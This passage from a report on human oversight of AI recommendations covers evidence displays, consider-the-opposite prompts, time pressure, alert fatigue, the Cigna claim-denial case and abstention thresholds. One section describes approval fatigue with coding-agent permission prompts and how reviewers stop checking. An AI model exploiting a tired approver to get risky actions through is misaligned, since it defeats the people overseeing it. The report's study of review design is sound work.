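| Hypothesis-driven | 0.267 | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.61 |

The hypothesis-driven group's Brier score was significantly better than those of the other two groups, and its members took no longer, at about 18 minutes for the whole task. But the gain is modest, and no group did as well as 0.25, the score this formula gives for putting 50% on every answer. The houses were hard to judge, and the model made half the cases more difficult.

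Over-reliance fell by about 20 percentage points in the hypothesis-driven group, as Miller's argument predicts. But it fell just as far in the explanation-only group, who saw no evidence about the other price bands, so hiding the recommendation seems to account for the whole fall. People who saw evidence on every option disagreed with a correct prediction 24% of the time, compared with 41% for those who saw only one set of evidence with no label. The additional evidence reversed most of the increase in under-reliance that came from hiding the recommendation.

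These rates measure agreement with the prediction, because two of the groups never saw it and so couldn't accept or reject it. The hypothesis-driven display did better than the banner described at the start, which only made people warier. Sensitivity was 0.61, roughly double that of the recommendation group, but this is still low and well below the figure of about 1 for people who judged fact-checks with the documents open.

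The choice of houses also favours the new display, because the model was wrong on half of them, and few offices would buy a model that inaccurate. If the model were wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and people behaved as they did in the experiment, those shown a recommendation would accept 74 wrong predictions and reject 160 right ones, making at least 234 errors. With the hypothesis-driven display, they would make at least 273. Following the model every time would produce only 100. The new display leads to fewer errors than a recommendation only once the model is wrong in about 24% of cases, and that threshold may be higher because people who reject a wrong price band may still choose another wrong one. People might also rely more on a better model, which would change these figures.

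#### What participants did with the evidence

In the second experiment, Le and colleagues gave the same 12 houses to 95 new participants and asked them to explain each choice in writing. They ran this separately because explaining a choice makes people think harder, which would have distorted the first experiment's results. After discarding 109 poor answers, they sorted the remaining 1,031 by whether the participant had used the model's evidence or had relied only on the features of the house and general knowledge.

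People in the recommendation group tended to use the features to check the model. One participant overruled it because the house was very old, which the model didn't seem to have taken into account. The explanation-only group often ignored the evidence, probably because linking it to a price band took too much effort. The hypothesis-driven group used the evidence more often than either of the other groups on all but two of the houses. They also noticed when the evidence didn't clearly favour one price band. For one house, the evidence for "low" and "medium" was about equally strong, and participants wrote that either could be right.

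For another house, the model's evidence for "medium" was all positive, and its evidence against "high" was strong. Every participant chose "medium", but the right answer was "high". Showing evidence for and against didn't prevent the mistake here, because the weights on both sides were wrong.

#### Do lay participants and a simple model limit the result?

Le and colleagues accept that experts may use such a display differently. It is hard to say whether experts would benefit more or less than lay people. Someone who knows little about houses in Iowa has more to gain from a list of pros and cons than an estate agent who already knows them, but an expert is better placed to discard evidence that shouldn't count. The researchers build this into their formula by letting the person multiply each weight by an importance factor. A dermatologist could set the factor to zero for dense hair in a photograph,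 however strongly the model associates it with a diagnosis, whereas a lay participant would not know to do so.

Using a simple model probably made the method look better than using lay participants did. The model was a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the weights of separate features, so the evidence on the screen was its actual reasoning. A neural network doesn't work that way, and a list of pros and cons for its answer is either an approximation of what the network did or text that a second program wrote about it. But naive Bayes also assumes that features are independent, and house features plainly aren't, because good builders tend to put in good kitchens. Some of the model's confident errors may come from the double counting described above, and better evidence might have produced better decisions.

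### The experiment that found no benefit

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, nearly repeated this experiment but got a different result. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. Participants saw 20 characteristics of each stranger, including age, part-time work and life satisfaction, and could earn up to £6 extra for accuracy. As before, a lower Brier score is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

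People who saw only the AI's recommendation had an average score of 0.173, where lower is better. The average was 0.185 for those who saw only the evidence on both sides, 0.201 for those who saw both the recommendation and the evidence, and 0.200 for those who worked without AI. The evaluative AI group did worst, at 0.230. They had the same two-sided evidence but had to click a button to see each side. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so the ranking may be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that showing evidence without a recommendation works better than giving a recommendation.

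Only 57 of the 91 people in the evaluative AI group opened the evidence in every round. The AI also seems to have replaced some of their own thinking. When asked afterwards how they had decided, people without AI named an average of 3.1 of the strangers' characteristics, compared with 1.6 in the evaluative AI group. Kornowicz sees this as possible automation bias, the problem the design was supposed to solve.

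Several things could explain the two studies' different results. Kornowicz's model was wrong about 5 of the 20 people in his pool, and judging by the figures from Le and colleagues, the two displays perform about equally well near that error rate. The model was also only slightly more accurate than the participants, which left less to gain. Each participant made only four judgements, so the scores were noisy. Kornowicz made the evidence optional because Miller recommends leaving the reviewer in control, but in a busy office even fewer people would probably open it.

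### Asking the reviewer to consider the opposite

A simpler approach is to leave the system unchanged and ask the reviewer to consider the case against its recommendation. The best-known source for this is *Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), a psychology experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. Participants told to be objective and unbiased still found the study on their own side more convincing. Another group, told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, did not show this bias.

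The second instruction gave readers a specific test to apply to each piece of evidence, which the appeal for fairness did not. The test resembles a likelihood ratio put into words, since the reader has to imagine how the same evidence would look if the conclusion were false.

Prompts to question one's own judgement have not transferred easily to professional work. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, turned several such prompts into a checklist for doctors called SLOW, which stands for "Sure?", "Look/Lacking/Link", "Opposite" and "Worst case scenario". In a randomised online trial that did not involve AI, doctors and medical students diagnosed ten written cases, each designed to trigger a particular mental error. Those who had to complete the checklist after each case got 2.8 right on average, compared with 3.1 for those without it.

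Only 76 of the roughly 300 people who started the trial gave usable answers, short of the 168 the researchers had wanted. Still, the margin of error rules out a gain of more than about half a case in ten. People with the checklist took hardly any longer than people without it, so they may have just clicked through. In separate interviews, 20 doctors and students worked through the cases aloud, and most used the checklist. Considering the opposite often led them to safer plans for the patient, even when the diagnosis stayed wrong. The trial would have missed that benefit because it counted only correct answers.

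Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested prompts of this kind on AI output. Their 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans and the resulting drafts for tasks such as summarising a news article or tidying up meeting minutes. Three of the five plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant ones. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

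People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty plans significantly less often than people who asked "what if". They didn't find the work more demanding, although users saw the "what if" question as more helpful. But no prompt produced a significantly lower rate of over-reliance than the "Proceed" button, so the experiment doesn't show that prompting works, only that one prompt is better than another.

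When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of a correct verdict were less than half as high with the assumptions prompt as with no prompt. The adjusted ranking of all four groups is the exact reverse of the raw one. The faulty plans were also easier to judge than the sound ones in the adjusted analysis, but harder in the raw results. Someone may have coded right and wrong answers the wrong way round in the adjusted analysis. If so, its result favours the assumptions prompt over none. Until the researchers clear this up, the experiment is poor support for either conclusion.

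### Having something else raise the objection

People asked to argue against themselves may raise weak objections, and a system could supply better ones. *Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2023) proposes a second program that questions the doctor about the decision instead of offering one. It would ask about the weakest evidence for the decision the doctor is about to make, the strongest evidence for the alternative, and any test nobody has done that could have changed the recommendation.

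They illustrate it with a 40-year-old man who had had back pain for over a year. A decision tool put his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28%, and the surgeon sent him to a programme of physical and psychological therapy instead. The pain persisted, and a physiotherapist there suspected a narrowing of the spinal canal. A scan confirmed it, and three months after surgery he had no symptoms. Contrary indicators had been present from the start. The pain spread to his legs when he walked and stopped when he rested, he leaned forward, and walking downhill hurt more than walking uphill.

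Haselager and colleagues think that a reflection machine could have redirected the surgeon as the physiotherapist did. That depends on whether anyone had entered the details about walking into the system. The tool they describe uses patient questionnaires, and a reflection machine with the same data would have the same gaps. The objection also turned out to be right in this case, but many patients with an estimate of 28% should not have surgery, and the machine would have questioned their doctors too. The paper is a proposal and reports no test of whether doctors make better decisions with the machine.

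*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which people could see a second opinion beside the AI's recommendation. When the second opinion always appeared, over-reliance on the AI fell but under-reliance rose, whether the opinion came from another person or another AI model. When participants could choose when to ask for a peer's opinion, over-reliance sometimes fell without the rise in under-reliance. People presumably ask when something about the case already bothers them.

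In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had a language model raise objections while groups of people made decisions with advice from a separate AI system. In some groups the model argued against that system's recommendation, and in others against the majority's view. Arguing against the recommendation showed some promise in helping groups rely on the AI when it was right and not when it was wrong, generally without much extra workload. Chiang and colleagues describe this as potential, which seems fair for one experiment. In a group, other members can also answer an objection or take it further, but a reviewer working alone has no one else to do this.

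### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence analysts have for decades had a formal method for weighing rival explanations, called *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, devised it and described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists every plausible hypothesis and the evidence in a matrix, then takes one item of evidence at a time and marks whether it is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Heuer tells analysts to count the inconsistent evidence because deception or bad luck can make a lot of evidence consistent with the wrong hypothesis.

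The matrix below applies the method to the woman with the doubled water bill.

| Evidence | The man lives with her | He moved out and left his post behind | He moved out, and a pipe is leaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| His letters come to her address | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Her water use has doubled | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| A landlord confirms that he lives elsewhere | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
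| Items against | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The letters had a ratio of 8 earlier because they distinguish her household from the many in which no man has ever appeared. They no longer help, because all three of these hypotheses include the man. A reviewer who works along the rows can see this, whereas someone building a case against her might put the letters at the top of the list. The matrix also suggests a simple next step: turning off the taps to see whether the meter keeps running.

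The matrix also has weaknesses. It shows no evidence against the leaking-pipe hypothesis, because that hypothesis includes a separate ad hoc explanation for each awkward fact. A leak that happens to start at the right moment is unlikely, but the matrix doesn't account for prior odds. It also doesn't distinguish a fact that nearly rules out a hypothesis from one that fits it slightly badly. The weight-of-evidence calculation handles both problems, but it requires numbers that nobody may have.

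Experiments have given the method little support. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, found that it reduced people's tendency to favour their first hypothesis, but only among participants without professional experience as analysts. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, compared analysts who had just learned the method with colleagues who had not. The trained analysts were better at judging how useful each piece of information was, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Adjusting the analysts' probabilities to add up to 100%, and then averaging them across people, cut the error by more than half.

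Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, examined how analysts use the method and found that those trained in it didn't follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent. None of these experiments used an AI system. Such a system could fill in the matrix in seconds and make sure that nobody skips a step, but it would also decide which cells to mark "inconsistent".

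### When the other side misleads

That is part of a wider problem with most of these designs, in which one system usually writes both the pros and the cons. If it misreads a document, the error can appear in both, as it did with the house that every participant got wrong. Language models make such errors harder to spot, because they can produce a fluent objection to anything on request. Reviewers can't tell from the fluency whether the file contains a fact with a ratio of 0.05 or one of 0.95. A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes, and it may not if it has much the same training and reads the same file. The person under review is often a better source. The woman in the example knows why the man's post comes to her flat, but the system has no record of the reason.

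Always giving equal space to both sides can also weaken good advice. Under-reliance was higher when Le and colleagues replaced the recommendation with evidence on every option, and when Lu and colleagues always showed a second opinion. If the evidence for a recommendation is overwhelming, giving a trivial objection equal prominence makes it look more important than it is. Showing the weight of each piece of evidence would help. Le and colleagues describe a seven-step scale of labels, from decisive evidence against a hypothesis to decisive evidence for it, which is easier to read than logarithms. But the labels depend on accurate likelihood ratios, and they can suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

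Designers still have good reason to show contrary indicators. In the benefits case, hiding the landlord's statement moves the probability from 33% to 91%, a far bigger distortion than showing a few weak objections would cause. But showing contrary indicators also leads reviewers to reject some good advice, and that loss grows as the system improves.

Reviewers may also learn to ignore dissent that arrives with every case, and they would have good reason to. If a devil's advocate objects to every recommendation, it is equally likely to object whether the recommendation is right or wrong, so the mere fact of an objection is not evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is 1). Only the content of the objection can be informative, and reading it takes effort. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, found something similar in human groups, where someone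 who sincerely disagreed stimulated more original thinking than someone playing the part.

One answer is to raise an objection only when it matters, for instance when removing a contrary indicator would change the recommended action. The landlord's statement would easily meet that test, but most small oddities in the file would not. None of the experiments above tried such a rule. Reviewers would probably come to treat a case without an objection as safe, though, much as the radiologists in the eye-tracking study looked less closely at mammograms where the AI had flagged nothing.

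## Time to review

Reviewers need time to open a source document, record a first judgement and read an objection, so the length of the working day limits how often they can do any of these.

- *Time allotted* is what the schedule or quota leaves for each case.
- *Time spent* is how long the reviewer has the case open before deciding.
- *Time on evidence* is the part of that spent examining the raw evidence, as opposed to reading the AI's answer, filling in the form or waiting for a page to load.

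A reviewer given ten minutes for a case may close it after two, having looked at the evidence for 15 seconds. Software usually records only the total time spent on a case, because it is the easiest to log. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice about listings from the German market, measures how long each participant spends on the listing screen and enforces a minimum of 20 seconds, but a participant can meet that minimum without looking at the listing.

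### The capacity sum

A reviewer who receives 400 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. If a proper check takes six minutes, the reviewer can check only 80 cases, and the other 320 go through without a proper check, even if the procedure requires one.

Checking all 400 cases takes 40 hours, so the organisation can hire four more reviewers. It can also reduce the number of cases, for example by using the AI for fewer kinds of decision, or choose 80 cases to check. If the AI is wrong in 40 of the 400, a random sample of 80 will contain about eight of its errors, so even a perfect reviewer would miss about 32. Choosing the cases where the AI is least certain should catch more errors, if its uncertainty predicts its mistakes. Either way, the organisation has automated the decisions it doesn't check, and in Europe it may have to give the people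 affected the safeguards for automated decisions.

Many organisations avoid the choice by asking the reviewer to look at all 400. Whether this helps depends on how well people can review in a hurry.

### What time pressure does

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked online participants to prescribe medicine to sick aliens using a set of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one the remaining 20%. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw two timers, one for the whole session and one suggesting a limit of 60 seconds per alien. The score in the table gives half marks for an inferior medicine, and over-reliance includes accepting the AI's recommendation of an inferior or wrong medicine.

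| | Score, no timers | Score, timers | Seconds per case, no timers | Seconds per case, timers | Over-reliance, no timers | Over-reliance, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | n/a | n/a |
| AI-first | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Human-first | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

When the AI's answer was shown first, time pressure raised over-reliance by 18 percentage points but lowered the score by only three points, compared with 15 for people without AI. The AI was usually right, and accepting an inferior medicine lost only half a mark. A hurried reviewer who relies on a decent AI may therefore decide better than a hurried person working without one. But the AI alone would have scored 70%, only about four points below the hurried reviewers who used it.

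The order of work also mattered more under time pressure. Without timers, AI-first and human-first review did not differ significantly in over-reliance. With timers, human-first review led to less over-reliance than AI-first review but took 14 seconds longer per case. Most of the experiments on order described earlier did not put people under time pressure, so they may understate how much human-first review can reduce over-reliance in a busy office.

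The effect of cutting review time depends on which step the organisation shortens. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study of human-first review by Cao and colleagues. Cutting the time for the first judgement had no consistent effect on reliance on the AI, while cutting the time for revising it usually made people rely on the AI less. Someone with no time to reconsider presumably keeps the answer they already have. That is often the AI's answer in AI-first review, but it is their own in human-first review, even when the AI has just corrected it.

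In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off between five-minute shifts. Once people had worked with a timer, they kept working fast without it. If the same happens at work, a team that normally rushes won't return to careful review when it has a quiet afternoon, though habits formed in 20 minutes of a game may be a poor guide to habits formed over years.

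#### Pathologists against a countdown

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to do a task from their own work, estimating the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts did this first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI system. They had a ten-second countdown for half the images in each round.

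A case counted as automation bias when an expert had first placed the image on the right side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA test, and then moved to the wrong side in agreement with the AI. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments without the countdown and in 19 of 280 with it. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the mistakes worse. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it.

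The evidence that time pressure made the experts' mistakes worse is weak. Rosbach and colleagues didn't test whether the difference in severity was statistically significant, and with only 19 widely scattered cases on each side, it could easily be chance. They have stronger evidence that the experts relied on the AI more when rushed. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate and 1 means adopting it, average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase. Greater reliance would make large errors more likely when the AI is far off, so it is a plausible explanation for worse mistakes, even if the severity figures don't establish it.

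The count of 19 also needs care, because the two estimates were weeks apart and some experts may have crossed the threshold through ordinary inconsistency. The denominator includes cases where the AI was right, so 7% isn't a rate of over-reliance. The countdown may be the biggest limitation. As the researchers point out, pathologists usually feel pressed by the number of cases waiting, and a ten-second clock on ten images does not reproduce that.

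### Does a forced wait help by itself?

If too little time increases reliance on the AI, making people wait might reduce it. Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, asked 47 online participants to predict whether students would pass a class. Participants saw the AI's prediction from the start and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, with no option to move on early. The researchers had reversed eight of the AI's 36 predictions, choosing cases where they expected people to know better.

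Participants disagreed with 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25 seconds. Their disagreement with the other predictions stayed near 10%, so they had not just become more sceptical overall. This is good evidence that 10 seconds was too short for the task. It is weaker evidence that waiting itself helps, because the researchers' pilot suggested that people needed between 10 and 25 seconds to do the task. Only 15 of the 47 said they frequently used all the time they had.

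Extra time did little to help participants catch errors they lacked the knowledge to recognise. The stated accuracy of the displayed predictions implies that the AI was also wrong, without any tampering, about seven of the other 28 students. Participants disagreed with roughly three of those 28 predictions, so they missed more than half of those seven errors even if every disagreement was justified.

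In Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment, 479 participants saw three facts about each student that the AI did not have. One group had about 18 seconds for every student. Another had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. A third had the same schedule and also saw whether the AI's confidence was high or low. On cases where the AI was both unsure and wrong, the groups were right 36.4%, 37.5% and 43.8% of the time. The extra time alone made almost no difference. Accuracy was higher in the group that also saw the AI's confidence, but no group saw the confidence label without the change in timing, so the label alone may explain the improvement.

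In cases where the AI was wrong, people who had the same 25 seconds but never saw its prediction were right 61.8% of the time. Seeing the wrong prediction reduced accuracy far more than the extra time improved it. This may also explain why the 30-second wait in the meal experiment reduced over-reliance, since it let people think about the photograph before they saw the AI's suggestion.

Allocating time by the AI's confidence did not improve overall accuracy, which was between 61% and 62% in all of these groups. The AI's confidence was at best a rough guide to whether it was right. By the published accuracy figures, 10 of its 16 errors fell among the 20 low-confidence cases and six among the 20 high-confidence ones. An office that checked only the low-confidence cases would miss those six. More time on them might have achieved little, though, because people working alone were right on only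 29.8% of the AI's confident errors. As a side effect of the schedule, people who were given no explanation agreed with the AI less on the quick, high-confidence cases, perhaps because the long pauses on other cases had made them think it was unreliable.

### Repetition and rare errors

Reviewers with plenty of time can still stop looking properly. One cause is the *low-prevalence effect*, in which people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people search cluttered images for tools. Searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

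*Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) describes follow-up experiments in which searchers' sensitivity stayed about the same when tools were rare, but they needed more suspicion before they would report one. This means that when a better AI makes fewer errors, a reviewer is more likely to miss each one. The shift is partly sensible, since a less suspicious reviewer can make fewer errors in total, as the table of thresholds near the start showed, but it does harm when a missed error is much worse than an unnecessary check. Short bursts of practice with many tools and full feedback helped searchers stay alert afterwards, which gives some support for planting known errors in a reviewer's queue.

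*Alert fatigue* is a related problem in hospitals. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of earlier studies, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety warnings. Many of those warnings were irrelevant, so overriding them was often right. But a doctor who has dismissed 50 pointless warnings may dismiss the next one without reading it, and a reviewer who has accepted 50 sound recommendations may likewise accept the next one without checking it.

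Many coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) ask for the user's permission before taking a risky step. Anthropic (2026), in *Claude Code auto mode*, reports that users of its agent approve 93% of these requests, and warns of "approval fatigue". An overall approval rate doesn't show how many bad requests get through. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that running the agent inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can act without asking, reduced permission requests by 84% in internal use.

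In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, said that people who repeatedly approve AI agents' actions will do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to nurses who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He would rather restrict what each agent can do, log its actions and hold the person who deployed it responsible for the results.

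Brandwine gave an experienced engineer's opinion, without figures on how fast approval gets worse. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, notes that Amazon also sells the services on which companies run such agents, and that human checkpoints slow those sales. Yet Amazon itself required additional reviews by senior engineers for code changes made with AI help after a series of incidents, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. This requirement is compatible with Brandwine's view if a few careful reviews of important changes replace hundreds of routine approvals. Holding someone responsible afterwards is a weaker substitute for review, because it may make people deploy agents more carefully but does not stop a bad action already under way.

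Speed makes the problem worse when several agents work together. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list as a possible failure that oversight reaches its limit faster than people can intervene. The number of cases then grows with the speed of the machines, while the reviewer still has an eight-hour day.

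### 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna

The American health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which compares the treatment on a claim with a list of the diagnoses that justify it. Cigna pays automatically if they match and otherwise sends the claim to one of its doctors. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said "We literally click and submit", and that 50 claims took 10 seconds.

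Doctors spend 100 hours on 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each. Spending six minutes on each would take 30,000 hours, or about 90 doctors working full time for those two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the list, told ProPublica that manual review would require hiring many more doctors.

The average can conceal some careful reviews, but only a few. If clicking takes 0.2 seconds per claim, as the former doctor's description implies, the remaining second per claim is enough for a six-minute check of one claim in 360.

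Cigna disputes this account and told reporters that the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them was "incorrect". Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* gives the company's version, in which a doctor individually reviews each mismatched claim, with no more than 50 sent at a time. Cigna says it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. Patients have already been treated by the time a claim is denied, and Cigna says most of them face no extra cost.

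These figures put the scale of the denials in proportion, but they don't resolve the concern about review time, because the 94% never reach a doctor and the 1.2 seconds applies to claims that doctors denied. Sending claims in groups of up to 50 is consistent with what the former doctor described. Patients have sued over the practice. Cigna replied that they had pleaded no facts showing an unlawful scheme, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*.

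It is also unclear whether PxDx is AI. Cigna (2023) describes it in a press release as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". A fixed procedure for matching codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, but there is no sign that this one involved machine learning. The case is relevant because the doctors were in the same position as someone reviewing an AI recommendation. A computer proposed a denial and a doctor signed it.

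It is not known how many of the denials were wrong. ProPublica reports that Cigna refused to cover a Maryland doctor's $350 blood test, calling it medically unnecessary, although it had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. But Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so successful appeals would reveal few of its mistakes. According to ProPublica, the figure of about 80% for overturned denials cited in news coverage applies to requests for approval before treatment, which PxDx does not handle. If the list was accurate, most of the 300,000 denials may have followed the policy correctly. Even so, the doctors spent so little time on them that they can have checked hardly any, and many American states require a doctor's review before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds.

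### Would minimum review times work?

An insurer or regulator could respond by locking the approve button for the first minute, but reviewers could wait out the lock without reading the evidence. In the first experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, most participants didn't regularly use all their time even when they had nothing else to do.

A long review can also be a sign of difficulty. Swaroop and colleagues describe research by Levy and colleagues in which people labelling clinical text spent longer on items with a wrong AI suggestion but still labelled them less accurately than the other items.

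Fast reviewers may also be right. An experienced radiologist can recognise some findings at a glance, and a benefits officer can reject a flag in seconds on seeing that the system has confused two people with the same name. Swaroop and colleagues split their participants by how often they accepted bad advice. The less reliant half were usually faster when they saw the AI's recommendation before answering, and about as accurate as when they answered first. On hard questions under time pressure, the more reliant half's accuracy rose from 55% to 70% when they had to answer first. A rule that slowed everyone would have wasted the less reliant half's time. The analysis was exploratory, but over-reliance early in the session predicted over-reliance later, so an organisation might be able to tell who needs slowing down.

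Over-reliance could not safely be identified from answer speed alone. The researchers say that over-reliant people answered faster, but their reported correlations, −0.04 and −0.02, are almost zero and far too small to be significant for the study's sample size. Either the correlations or the significance levels must be misprinted.

A uniform minimum time per case can even reduce the number of full checks. If 10 seconds is enough to pass an obvious case, the reviewer with 400 cases has time for 70 full six-minute checks. With a one-minute minimum, the reviewer has only 80 minutes to spare, which is enough to extend 16 cases to six minutes.

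A limit on caseload avoids most of these problems. It restricts the employer, who sets the quota, and leaves the reviewer free to move time from easy cases to hard ones. It does not guarantee that reviewers use the time well, and it costs money, which is presumably why employers prefer a timer. A very low minimum review time may still be useful as an alarm. No doctor can open a patient's file, read it and reach a decision in 1.2 seconds, so an approval that fast should prompt a check on whether the reviewer looked at the case at all.

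## A real option to abstain

A reviewer who runs out of time or finds strong evidence on both sides may have no good reason to accept or reject the recommendation. Abstention gives the reviewer a third choice.

### What happens to the case

If the AI recommends stopping payments to the woman whom the benefits office suspected of having an undeclared partner, her case can go several ways.

| Event | Who chooses it | What happens to her case |
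|---|---|---|
| Rejection | The reviewer | Her payments continue and the case closes |
| Delay | The reviewer | The same reviewer keeps the case until more evidence arrives |
| Return | The reviewer | Whoever compiled the file gets it back, to fill a gap or correct an entry |
| Escalation | The reviewer | A more senior or more specialised person takes over the decision |
| Withheld advice | The AI system | The reviewer gets no recommendation and still has to decide |

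Delay, return and escalation are all forms of abstention, because the reviewer has not decided whether to stop the payments. Rejection is a decision, though it also keeps the recommendation from going through that day. An office that logs all four as "not accepted" won't know how many people are still waiting for an answer.

Computer scientists also use "abstention" to mean that a machine withholds its advice and passes the case to a person. Other terms for this are "selective prediction", "deferral" and, confusingly, "the reject option". A human reviewer who abstains passes the case to another person or postpones the decision.

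### When abstaining is the best choice

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives his rule for a yes-or-no question. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for no answer, the system should answer yes when the probability of yes is above 1 − *c*, answer no when it is below *c*, and abstain in between. With *c* at 0.2, it should answer yes above 80% and no below 20%.

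The same reasoning works for a person with a referral button, except that the two possible mistakes rarely cost the same. Suppose that wrongly stopping an honest woman's payments does 100 units of damage and wrongly continuing them does 20. Referring the case to an officer who can visit her costs 5. Write *p* for the probability that she has an undeclared partner. The expected costs are then:

- Act (stop the payments): 100(1 − *p*), because this is a mistake only if she has no partner.
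- Decline (continue them): 20*p*, because this is a mistake only if she has one.
- Refer: 5, whatever the truth.

Acting has a lower expected loss than referring when 100(1 − *p*) is less than 5, or *p* is above 95%. Declining has a lower expected loss than referring when 20*p* is less than 5, or *p* is below 25%. Between 25% and 95%, the reviewer should refer. Without a referral button, the reviewer can only act or decline. Those two options have the same expected loss when 100(1 − *p*) = 20*p*, at a *p* of about 83%, so the reviewer should act above that figure and decline below it.

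In general, let *A* be the loss from wrongly acting, *D* the loss from wrongly declining and *r* the loss from referring the case. The reviewer should act when the probability that acting is right is above 1 − *r*/*A*, decline when it is below *r*/*D*, and refer the case in between. As *r* rises, the range for referral narrows from both ends.

| Cost of referral | Decline below | Act above |
|---|---|---|
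| 2 | 10% | 98% |
| 5 | 25% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 90% |
| 15 | 75% | 85% |
| 16.7 | 83% | 83% |

When the loss from referring a case reaches 16.7, no case is worth referring, because the reviewer's average loss from deciding even the most finely balanced case is only 16.7.

With all three facts in her file, the woman had a 33% chance of having an undeclared partner. Referring her case was slightly better than declining, at 5 against 6.6, where lower is better. When the system hid the landlord's statement, the same reviewer put the chance at 91%. A reviewer who couldn't refer the case would then stop her payments, because 91% is above the 83% threshold, but one who could refer it would still send an officer to see her. A referral option can therefore protect people when the system leaves out evidence, as long as whoever takes the case looks beyond the file.

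Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues (2019), in *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said*, apply similar reasoning to forensic examiners. They give a correct identification a value of 1 and a false one a value of 0, so the expected value of saying "identification" is the probability that the suspect left the trace. They assume that "inconclusive" is worth the same whether or not the suspect left it. To find that value, examiners ask themselves what chance of an identification being correct rather than false they would consider exactly as good as a certain "inconclusive". An examiner who answers 95% should still say "inconclusive" when the probability is 94%. On these values, a false identification would be a greater loss than the waste of good evidence that critics see in such an answer.

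The weak point of any such rule is the probability estimate. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs badly when the estimates are very inaccurate. Human reviewers seldom have a numerical estimate, but a rough range can be enough. A reviewer who is confident that the probability is between 40% and 80% knows to refer the case. Cases near the upper limit are harder, because few people can tell a 93% probability from a 96% one.

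The cost of 5 also has to include mistakes made by whoever takes the case. If the visiting officer would know no more than the reviewer, referral adds a delay without reducing the risk of error.

### What makes the option real

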